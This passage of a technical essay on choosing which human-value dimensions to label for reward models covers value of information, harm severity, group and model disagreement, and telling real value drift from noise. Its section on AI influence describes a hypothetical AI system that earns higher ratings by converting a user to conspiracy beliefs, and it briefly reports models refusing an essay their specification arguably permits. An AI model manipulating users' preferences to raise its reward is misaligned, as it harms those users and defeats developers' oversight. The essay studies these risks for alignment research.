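A developer could instead spend labels where the estimates are poorest. The usual measure is the standard error. If each comparison $i$ has answers that differ by $d_{ik}$ on dimension $k$, and $P_i$ is the probability that the annotator picks the first answer, then for a dimension that doesn't overlap with the others

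$$\mathrm{SE}(w_k) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\,d_{ik}^2}}.$$

Five hundred closely matched comparisons in which the answers differ by one point give a standard error of 0.09, and fifty give 0.28. Ranking dimensions by uncertainty therefore favours those the developer has neglected, which may mean emoji use rather than accuracy. That is sometimes right, but the developer may have neglected a dimension because it hardly matters.

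This rule can also request labels that won't help. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated how 24 features of an answer affected choices in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. That was enough data for most features, but the estimated effects of explicit and implicit agreement with the user overlapped so much that neither is reliable alone. Merging the two features, or collecting labels on answers that agree in only one of these ways, is a better response than collecting more labels of the same kind.

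The standard error also doesn't show whether better knowledge would change what the AI does. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) make this objection to recommender systems that choose questions by how much information the answers carry, because often only a little of that information helps decide which item to recommend.

### Effect on the AI's choices

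The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013, first presented in 1993) applies this idea to preferences, using the example of a host deciding where to hold a party. The expected utility is 0.61 indoors and 0.60 outdoors, but the host is unsure how much they would enjoy having it indoors. Because the options are so close, resolving that uncertainty could change the decision. If the outdoor option were at 0.20, the same uncertainty would hardly matter.

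*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health researchers, gives a formula for learning one unknown quantity exactly. For the weight on dimension $k$, with $U(a)$ the utility of giving answer $a$, it is

$$V_k = \mathbb{E}_{w_k}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\mid w_k\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big].$$

The first term is the average utility if the developer could learn $w_k$ before choosing. The second is the expected utility of the best choice on current knowledge. Learning $w_k$ has zero value if the same choice is best whatever $w_k$ turns out to be. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three factors that make the value large: uncertainty about the parameter, a strong influence on the outcome, and doubt about which choice is best.

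With two answers and independent, normally distributed beliefs about the weights, the formula has a simple solution. Let $\mu$ be the expected lead of one answer over the other, $s_k$ the standard error of the weight, and $\tau_k = |d_k|\,s_k$. Then

$$V_k = \tau_k\,\varphi(\mu/\tau_k) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\tau_k),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Suppose a health chatbot can give a short reply or a detailed one, with these invented figures:

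| Dimension | Estimated weight | Standard error | Short reply's lead in score | Value of learning the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Thoroughness | 0.25 | 0.04 | −2 | 0.004 |
| Brevity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.076 |
| Emoji | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

The short reply leads by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Accuracy has the largest weight, but learning that weight exactly would not help here because the replies are equally accurate. The weight on emoji is the most uncertain, but it could rarely change which reply wins. Brevity has neither the largest nor the most uncertain weight, yet learning its weight is worth about nine times as much as learning the weight on emoji. If brevity's true weight is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the detailed reply should win. A real ranking would average this calculation over the many prompts the chatbot receives.

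In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) computed such values exactly for 43 planning tasks in which an AI agent has to question a person who knows facts missing from the records. In one task, planning a candy blend, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about it gains nothing. Asking about the price of maltose is worthwhile because it does change the recipe.

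Their results also show that the value of a fact depends on what else the planner knows. In a task about scheduling rides, not knowing one vehicle's deadline can cause a 35% loss when the planner has only the records, but under 1% once the planner knows everything else. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride causes no loss in the first case and a 14% loss in the second. A developer therefore can't rank dimensions by this measure once and keep the list, because a round of labels that settles the weight on brevity will change the value of asking about thoroughness.

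Calculating which dimensions are worth asking about is probably safer, though less convenient, than relying on a language model's output. The four models that Tang and colleagues tested were poor at a similar task, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of those that didn't.

Two refinements make the measure more practical. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restricts questions to differences between behaviours that could each still turn out to be best. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract a penalty for asking, so the AI agent stops asking and acts when no question is worth its penalty. Their agent questions a single user before acting, for instance before recommending a flight. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18. A labelling scheme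 could use the same rule to end a round early.

### Severity of harm

Calculating the value of information requires utilities that reflect how much harm a mistake does, and rewards fitted to preference comparisons are a poor measure of harm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers reflects how consistently people choose one over the other. If 99% of people prefer the correctly spelled answer, the gap is 4.6, but if 75% prefer the answer that tells a patient to see a doctor, the gap is only 1.1. In these units, a spelling mistake would count as about four times as serious as leaving out the advice.

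Severity has to come from outside the labels. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues simply set the utility of a correct medical diagnosis at 10 and of a correctly guessed animal at 1. More generally, the expected harm from a wrong weight is

$$H_k = (\text{share of conversations where it changes the choice}) \times (\text{harm per wrong choice}).$$

Suppose a wrong weight on brevity changes the reply in one conversation in five, with a harm of 1 each time, and a wrong weight on medical confidentiality changes it in one conversation in 10,000, with a harm of 5,000. The expected harms per conversation are 0.2 and 0.5, so confidentiality ranks first, although it would rank close to last if dimensions were ranked by their effect on ordinary choices.

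The weak point is the probability, since nobody can estimate a one-in-10,000 event well from a few thousand labels. Tang and colleagues avoid probabilities by using minimax regret, the loss that remains in the worse case even under the safest plan:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\text{loss of plan } x \text{ if } h \text{ is false},\ \text{loss of plan } x \text{ if } h \text{ is true}\}.$$

This suits rare disasters, but it can also push any imaginable disaster to the top of the list, however unlikely.

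Rubric designers use rougher methods. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into four classes (nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication) with increasing base weights, then adjusts the weights towards the criteria that the model keeps failing. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) distinguishes criteria that guard against errors from criteria that reward content. The penalty for breaking an error criterion should be at least as large as the points an answer could gain by meeting more content criteria. If a wrong dose loses three points and each extra fact adds two, an answer with a wrong dose and two extra facts scores higher than an answer with neither.

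Severity is the only criterion for which expert judgment seems practical. Rating the severity of 50 dimensions takes 50 ratings, or a few hundred with a panel, while estimating all the weights would take 100,000 labels a year.

### Disagreement between people and groups

A dimension may also deserve attention because people differ about it. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and gives dimension $k$ a weight of $w_{g,k}$, the spread between groups is

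$$D_k = \sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(w_{g,k}-\bar w_k)^2},$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the population average. Suppose half of users like emoji (a weight of 0.6) and half dislike them equally (−0.6). The average weight is zero, so emoji come last by size, but their spread of 0.6 may be the largest on the list. Spread also differs from uncertainty. With enough labels the standard error of the average falls almost to zero, while the two groups stay as far apart as before.

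Disagreement is hard to measure in a way that helps a sampler choose dimensions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The share of answers on which raters differed at all ranged only from 84.5% for sensitivity to 86.2% for helpfulness, so a sampler that ranked dimensions by this share would be choosing almost at random.

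Gaps between groups varied much more. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity. Conservatives rated answers about 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did, but there was no significant gap between men and women. Helpfulness ratings differed only by age. The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they most likely describe odds, not average scores.

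These ratings are scores on a dimension ($f_k$), not weights, so the 18% gap may reflect different thresholds for toxicity rather than different priorities. To find differences in weights, a scheme would need to have the groups compare answers whose scores they agree on.

### Disagreement between AI models

Human disagreement is expensive to measure, so a cheaper signal would be useful. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a study with several contributors from Anthropic, compared 12 models' answers to more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. A language model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The study measured disagreement on each request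 as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using whichever value divided the models more.

Disagreement between models was a good sign of unclear rules. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and three AI evaluators checked five OpenAI models against it. All five models fell short of the specification on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The high-disagreement examples the researchers examined often involved principles that contradicted each other or could be read in several ways. The evaluators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but inconsistent evaluations are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

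No people rated anything in this comparison, so it supports using model disagreement to find conflicts that a developer has not settled, but not to measure what matters to the public. High disagreement is a reason to ask people about a value, but low disagreement doesn't justify leaving that value out, because the models may all have the same problem. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the specification requires models to present any point of view. Comparing models would also fail to reveal drift, because they all learned from past data.

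### Significant to whom?

The result of every measure so far depends on whose weights go into it. Suppose 10% of users give respect for religious rules a weight of 1.5 and the rest give it 0.1, for an average of 0.24. If everyone gives tidy formatting a weight of 0.3, formatting ranks higher, even though the minority cares five times as much about religious rules as anyone does about formatting.

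A developer can make the choice explicit. Let $s_{g,k}$ be the significance of dimension $k$ to group $g$ on whichever measure the developer prefers, and combine the groups as

$$S_k = \Big(\sum_g p_g\, s_{g,k}^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, strong concerns count for more, until only the most concerned group matters. At $q = 2$, religious rules score 0.48 and formatting still scores 0.3, so the order reverses. Data cannot determine the right $q$, because choosing it means deciding how far a strong concern of a few should outweigh a mild concern of many. Setting $q$ very high is statistically risky, because 50 dimensions and 20 groups produce 1,000 estimates, many from small samples, and chance will account for much of the size of the largest ones.

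Ali and colleagues provide some evidence that combining people's answers too early hinders even the developer's own aims. They trained models to be less toxic using the same ratings processed in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, against 0.158 for majority votes, a 53% larger effect. Keeping only the items on which all raters agreed reduced it by only 0.039. Having more training examples can't be the whole explanation, because averaging, which also leaves one label per item, did nearly as well as keeping everything (0.229). Unlike a majority vote, an average retains some information about how strongly the outvoted raters felt.

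The study has clear limits. Its sample contained too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. The answers came from one small model without safety training, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The study shows that minority ratings help to reduce toxicity, but not that any particular minority was better served.

### Criteria that count and criteria that reveal

The closest tested method for choosing among criteria is Rubric Response Theory, which Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. It addresses a smaller version of the same budget problem. When developers train a model with rubrics, an AI judge checks every criterion on every answer, which is the slowest part of training. Developers can use the method to choose which of these checks to skip.

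It borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind adaptive exams, and treats each criterion like an exam question with two properties. Difficulty, $b$, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. Discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. An answer of quality $z$ passes with probability

$$P = F\big(a(z-b)\big),$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small neural network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works on rubrics it has never met.

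How much a verdict can reveal about quality is its Fisher information. The larger the total information from all the verdicts, the smaller the error in the estimated quality. With a logistic curve, the information from one criterion is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

A criterion that answers pass half the time gives 0.25 $a^2$ of information, where $a$ is its discrimination, and one that they pass 95% of the time gives 0.0475 $a^2$. The first gives about 5.3 times as much information if both have the same discrimination. Similarly, a question that nearly every student gets right is a poor way to rank them. Doubling a criterion's discrimination quadruples its information. Yazdani and colleagues use a curve based on the normal distribution, which reduces the advantage of the criterion passed half the time to about 2.8 times.

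For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. The AI judge checks the criterion that is most informative across the group, and the method then re-estimates the quality of all eight answers. These two steps repeat, each time with the criterion that is now most informative, until the budget runs out. The final quality estimates serve as rewards.

One test measured how many checks the method could skip while the training signal still had a 95% correlation with the signal from the full rubric:

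| How the method chose criteria | Share left unjudged |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% |
| By discrimination alone | 13.0% |
| By information, calculated once | 19.3% |
| By information, updated after each verdict | 21.0% |

In a second test, Yazdani and colleagues trained models with half the checks. The resulting answers satisfied almost the same share of criteria as answers from ordinary training with full judging (within 0.1 points of 73.4%, averaged over four datasets). That comparison is a little generous, because their own method reached 74.6% with full judging. Halving the checks therefore lowered its score by roughly 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 when half were skipped at random. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.4-point difference could be chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from the better way of combining verdicts rather than from the choice of criteria.

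The results may not carry over to human values. The judge was an AI, GPT-5.5, whose repeated verdicts differed from their consensus only 1.3% of the time, and people are far less consistent. The method also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one shared quality, so that a better answer is more likely to pass each of them. Brevity and thoroughness break this assumption, as do privacy and public safety when they conflict. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several qualities instead of one.

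The most useful idea for dynamic sampling is the distinction between how much a criterion should count and how much its result reveals about an answer's quality. Suppose 99% of answers pass the criterion "does not recommend a dangerous dose". That criterion should count for more than any other in the rubric. But it reveals only about a twenty-fifth as much about the quality of a typical answer as a criterion that half of answers pass, assuming both separate good answers from bad ones equally well. A sampler that chose criteria by information alone would almost always skip it, and would be slow to detect if more answers began to fail.

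### Why no simple rule is enough

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested several easy rules that a developer might hope would work well enough in general. Each rule chooses which situations to label with rewards. The tests used simulated environments, where a learning program has a full record of what happened but has the reward for only the labeled situations.

No rule for choosing which situations to label worked best in every environment. In TwoRooms, where the program has to get from one room to another, labelling half of the situations at random achieved an average return of 0.7 out of 1. Favouring those that came up most often achieved only 0.2, because such a rule tends to miss the rarely visited passage between the rooms. In CliffWalk, random labelling achieved an average return of −1,236, while favouring the situations that the program currently visited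 most achieved −87. A developer would have needed to know the layout to predict whether favouring frequently visited situations would help.

A more expensive method came close to the best possible selection in most cases. It adds one situation at a time, always the one whose label most improves the trained program:

$$\Delta(s \mid S) = \text{performance with } S \cup \{s\} \text{ labelled} - \text{performance with } S \text{ labelled}.$$

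This method measures the value of information by experiment instead of calculating it from beliefs. Using it to choose 10 of 50 preference dimensions would require training and evaluating 455 models, compared with about 10 billion to try every possible set. Training 455 models is feasible with small reward models but not with full-sized chatbots. The method also needs labels for all 50 dimensions in advance, so it can only show which dimensions were worth asking about in data already collected.

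The experiments used small artificial worlds and simple video games with exact, unchanging rewards and no human labels, so the numbers don't transfer to human values, but one pattern probably does. In the best selections, traps and other penalties were labelled early, even on a small budget, because a program that doesn't know where the traps are can't learn to avoid them. Medical confidentiality is similar because breaches can be severe, but it rarely decides which answer wins and would rank low on most of the measures above. An allocation rule that combines significance with drift therefore needs a separate term for severity.

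## Telling a change in values from noise

Suppose a developer collects 500 comparisons for each of 50 values this year and again next year, and nobody's values change in between. The results will still differ. The standard error of each year-on-year difference is about 3 percentage points, and the largest apparent change among the 50 values will typically be about 8 points. A rule that directs extra comparisons to the fastest-changing value would direct them to that value. The error is larger for values that get only the minimum number of comparisons. With 50 a round, the standard error is 10 points, so most of the large apparent changes will be in the values that the developer has measured least precisely.

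Part of this error comes from asking different people each year, and part from response instability. Larger samples reduce the effect of both on a group average, but they can't show whether individuals have changed or whether people answered one whole round less carefully than the last. To find that out, a developer has to ask some people the same question more than once.

### Comparing two switching rates

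In the basic design, people answer the same question twice in one session, perhaps twenty minutes apart, and twice again in a session weeks or months later. People's values hardly change in twenty minutes, so how often they change their answers within a session measures response instability. If they change their answers more often between sessions than within them, some of their weights have probably changed.

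A little algebra shows why the comparison works. Let $p$ be the probability that a person picks answer A in the first session and $q$ the probability in the second, and assume that every answer is an independent draw. Subtracting the average within-session switching rate from the between-session rate gives

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{between}}-\underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{within}}=(p-q)^2 .$$

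The excess is zero unless the person's underlying probability changes, however erratic their answers are. When Ana's weights drifted in the e-book example, her probability of choosing answer A fell from 0.73 to 0.38. She would switch answers 43.3% of the time within a session and 55.5% of the time between sessions. The excess is the difference, about 12 points, which equals the square of the 0.35 change in probability. Because the change is squared, moderate drift is hard to detect. If everyone's probability moved by 0.10, the excess would be one percentage point.

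Detecting a small excess takes many people. Suppose that 400 people answer, 12% of them switch within a session and 15% switch between sessions. If we treat the two rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{400}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{400}}\approx 2.4 \text{ points.}$$

The excess of 3 points is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 1,600 people, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points and the same excess would be 2.5 standard errors, so it would probably be real. Assuming independence slightly overstates the standard error, because the same people supply both rates, and those who switch within a session are probably more likely to switch between sessions too. If the two kinds of switching had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for 400 people would be 2.0 points, which is still too large to rule out chance.

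Four answers from each of 1,600 people make 6,400 labels for one question. Doing this for all 50 values would take 320,000 labels, over three times as many as the yearly programme that selective sampling is supposed to make cheaper. A developer could test only a few values that already seem to be changing, or repeat several questions per value so that each person contributes more evidence.

Group averages are easier to track, but they can stay the same while many individuals switch answers. If 60 of the 400 people switch between sessions, 30 in each direction, the share choosing answer A doesn't change. If all 60 switch from A to B, that share falls by 15 percentage points. Balanced switching may be noise or a real split, in which half of the switchers have come to care more about privacy and the other half less. Researchers can use the excess switching rate, but not the average, to tell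 these apart.

An average can reveal little about individuals. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For one pair of patients, the answers split 53% to 47% overall. People answering at random could have produced that split, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, so most of them had a view, with roughly as many favoring one patient as the other.

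Memory can bias the comparison of switching rates. People who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer, which lowers switching within a session and makes ordinary instability between sessions look like drift. Boerstler and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the order of the patients' features and swapping the side on which each patient appeared.

The difficulty of the questions matters even more when a scheme compares one value with another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with constant weights who is asked the same question twice switches answers 50% of the time when the two options have equal rewards, but only 9% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people analysed, Boerstler and colleagues found individuals about 99% stable on one-sided pairs and 86% to 88% stable on contested ones. A value whose questions are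 close calls will therefore have a high switching rate even if nobody's weights change, so raw switching rates are a poor way to rank values. This problem is hard to avoid because close calls also reveal the most about a weight.

### A test with 404 people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar kidney study with many more people. Each comparison described two hypothetical patients by eight features, including years of life gained, number of child dependants, past violent crimes and drinking habits. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Two of these had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, while the hardest two had four favouring each patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 in all five.

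For each person and repeated question, the study defines response stability as

$$\text{RS}=\frac{\text{number of times the person gave their more common answer}}{\text{number of times they saw the question}} .$$

The measure runs from 0.5 to 1. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on harder questions. Someone who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time will give two different answers to a repeated question 18% of the time, so these figures aren't switching rates like those in the example above. The measure also overstates the stability of erratic people when there are few repeats, since a person who flipped a coin six times would score 66% on average. Keswani and colleagues repeated questions both within and between sessions but pooled the results into one figure, which can't separate drift from response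 instability.

Their second measure comes closer to doing so. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}} .$$

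If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.70.

Models fitted to different sessions with the same person disagree partly because each is fitted to so few choices. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating respondents who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed on only about 88% of pairs. Agreement was about 80% for the same real person and about 74% for two different people. More than half of the apparent change in a real person's model would therefore appear even if that person's choices were perfectly consistent.

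Noise of this kind should be about the same whether two sessions are two or ten days apart. In the larger study, however, agreement between a person's models fell as the gap between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). This is the best sign in the data that some of the change was lasting, but the correlation is weak, and growing practice or boredom could also produce it.

Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures and looked at how each group's models changed. They measured a model's complexity by its entropy,

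$$-\sum_{k=1}^{8}s_k\ln s_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance. Someone who decides on a single feature scores 0, and someone who relies equally on all eight scores 2.08.

| Answers | Model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple from the start, and simpler later, with more reliance on the top feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex at the start, then simpler |
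| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Complex throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most complex, with large changes in the importance of features |

Keswani and colleagues report that the last group's model shift rose strongly across sessions, but they calculate model shift by summing the squared changes from each session to the next. This sum can never fall, so it would also rise for someone whose weights jumped back and forth around a fixed point. The group may contain people who were changing their minds, people who were answering carelessly, or both.

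Instability also made people harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Most of this gap could arise without any drift in people's values. If a person departs from their usual answer to a question one time in five, no model can predict their answer correctly much more than 80% of the time.

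A better test of drift is whether a model trained on one session gets worse on later ones. For the least stable group, it got significantly worse with three of the four training sessions, but the decline was modest. After training on the first session, the error rate in this group started at about 24% and rose by roughly one percentage point each time the number of later questions doubled. Over this period, erratic answers caused much more error than outdated ones.

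Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and the whole study lasted at most two weeks, so it could not capture the kind of value change that opinion surveys record over decades. It is best read as measuring how much people's answers vary when their values have almost no time to change. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently.

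### Fatigue, practice and second thoughts

The evidence is mixed on whether inattention explains unstable answers. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. On the pair with the 53–47 split, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. People could go back after every choice but did so less than 2% of the time, so slips of the mouse can't explain much. Answers were less stable when the two patients were closer on the person's own fitted weights. In the later study, though, the least stable group answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models, which is some evidence of carelessness.

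Carelessness can also distort weights, and collecting more labels won't fix this. Suppose a person would normally choose answer A with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If they are tired and pick at random on one question in ten, the probability falls to 0.71 and the fitted difference to 0.89. The same happens on every dimension, so a tiring round of questions makes people appear to care less about everything. A developer who sees all the weights shrink together should therefore suspect a problem with the questionnaire before concluding that the public's values have changed. Ratios between weights are a safer guide because they change much less.

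People may also form their preferences while answering. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation has to work out during the survey how much drinking habits should count. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on this process. For instance, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Making a choice can also change later preferences, because people come to value the option they picked more highly, especially if their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention.

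This is a problem for any scheme that returns to the same people every year, because the repeated questions may make their answers more stable or shift them. A developer can check for this by adding a group of first-time respondents to the later round. If the newcomers' weights match the returning group's first-round weights, practice is a more likely explanation for any shift than a change in society. Practice may also explain why the two groups with stable answers in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features.

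A considered change of mind differs from noise because the person has a reason for it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such changes with BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer and then asks again after they may have acted on it. For example, if someone discusses a trip with ChatGPT and later gets a booking confirmation by email, the extension shows the original answer and asks whether they would now rate it differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

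People revised their trust ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations, lowering them in 32, and the average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale. Of the five reported dimensions, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the five tests. Relevance ratings changed even more often, in 54 conversations, but a third of those changes were upward. Asking people whether they would change a rating may have prompted some of them to do so, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't rule out hindsight bias.

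The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and then learned that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe and ended up with less food than expected. Both had good reason to lower their ratings, because they had learned that a particular answer was worse than it looked, but nothing suggests that they had come to care more about accuracy or usefulness. In the weighted sum, only the score $f_k$ changed, not the weight $w_k$. A scheme that treated every revised rating as drift would wrongly record a change in values, although the revised rating is probably the better label for training the reward model.

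### Influence by the AI itself

People's values may also change because of the AI system that the developer is training. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, building on earlier warnings, give this concern a formal definition. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's state of mind at time $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI's way of behaving, $\pi$, influences the person if

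$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing and $H$ is the number of steps. In other words, the comparison is with how the person would have changed without the AI, because people's preferences change anyway.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one earns the system −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and every later one earns +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. Bob ends up satisfied with an outcome he would have objected to at the start.

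Regularly collecting new labels may not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob is a believer, he may tell the developer that he wants more of the same. Dynamic sampling could make the problem worse, because it would flag Bob's preference as fast-changing, collect extra labels that confirm the change, and train the next model to follow it.

There is some experimental evidence that ordinary conversations with AI can change people's values, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values, rating items from 1 to 6. Before writing their advice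 on the second dilemma, and only that one, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

The main outcome was a score for personal focus, which compares the importance of achievement, pleasure and independence with that of tradition, security and concern for others. Compared with the reading group, people moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points after talking with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are small to medium effects, about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. They came mostly from higher scores for self-enhancement (achievement and power), and people did not report caring much less about others.

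The shift didn't last. People spent about six minutes on the third dilemma, without AI, and afterward the three groups were within 0.1 points of the reading group. None of the differences was significant. The study can't show whether the conversation itself caused the shift, because people who had one also spent about four minutes longer on the task. How much people liked their chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

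Even a ten-minute shift in values matters if the developer measures values while it lasts. Annotators often talk to a model and then judge its answers immediately, as they did for PRISM. If one year's value questions come before the conversation and the next year's come after it, a temporary shift could look like drift. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before people use the AI or well afterwards. Both rounds of questions in a switching test should also come before the conversation, or the shift will count as ordinary instability.

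Waiting won't remove every kind of influence. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chatbot conversations aimed at changing people's moral judgments had an effect that lasted two weeks, while neutral conversations had none. To detect lasting influence, a developer needs a comparison group. If the average weight on independence rises by 0.20 among people who use the model and by 0.12 among people who don't, the difference of 0.08 estimates the model's effect. This estimate is reliable only if the groups are otherwise alike, and people who avoid AI probably differ from those who use it. Random assignment would solve that problem in a trial of a few weeks, but it is unlikely to be practical for several years.

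### Deciding which changes to follow

The model may need to ignore even a change that is certainly real. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those from reflection or experience, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. The two can look identical in the data. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have discovered what they really cared about, in which case the model should follow their later answers. But if they got tired and stopped reading the other features, their earlier answers are better. Recording more choices of the same kind won't show which of these happened.

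Whether a shift in labels reflects changed values or noise also affects how to retrain the model. If people have changed their minds, it makes sense to give recent labels more weight. For random errors, a training method that tolerates wrong labels is more suitable, because favouring recent labels would throw away good old labels for equally noisy new ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for handling changes that the AI itself may have caused, and find a serious flaw in each. Following people's initial preferences locks them in and blocks moral progress. Following their final preferences places no limit on how the system may change them. Following the preferences people would have had without the AI avoids some of these problems, but rules out AI that helps people think better than they would have alone. The most cautious option is to accept only behaviour that every version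 of the person, before and after the change, considers at least as good as having no AI, but in Bob's case this rules out any action by the system.

Kanwal and Tran prefer to judge a change by how it came about. They ask, among other things, whether the new preference is coherent, whether the person endorses it on reflection, whether it rests on good information, and whether manipulation played a part. These seem like the right criteria for a developer deciding whether to follow a change, though none is easy to measure. Somebody also has to decide how much reflection is enough, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

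Much of this is reason to ask people why they changed their answers. That need not take much effort, because only those who switched have to explain. In the example with 400 people, 60 switched between sessions. Based on the within-session rate, about 48 would probably have switched anyway, and the developer wants to know whether the other 12 have something in common. Each of the 60 could see both of their answers and say which one they now stand by and why. The developer would then have reason to record a near-tie for someone who couldn't decide and to discard a label from someone who misread the question. If several people mention the same event or experience, the change is more likely to be real and to spread.

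However, people's accounts of their reasons are not fully reliable. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score the importance of each feature, then compared those scores with the importance inferred from their choices. The mismatch was largest among the people with the most stable answers, who seemed to base their decisions on a few features but reported that more of them mattered. They may have been describing how they thought they ought to decide, which is arguably also a value, and one that researchers could not have inferred from their choices alone. Stated reasons are therefore more useful for classifying changes than for setting the weights.

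## How fast values change and when to ask again

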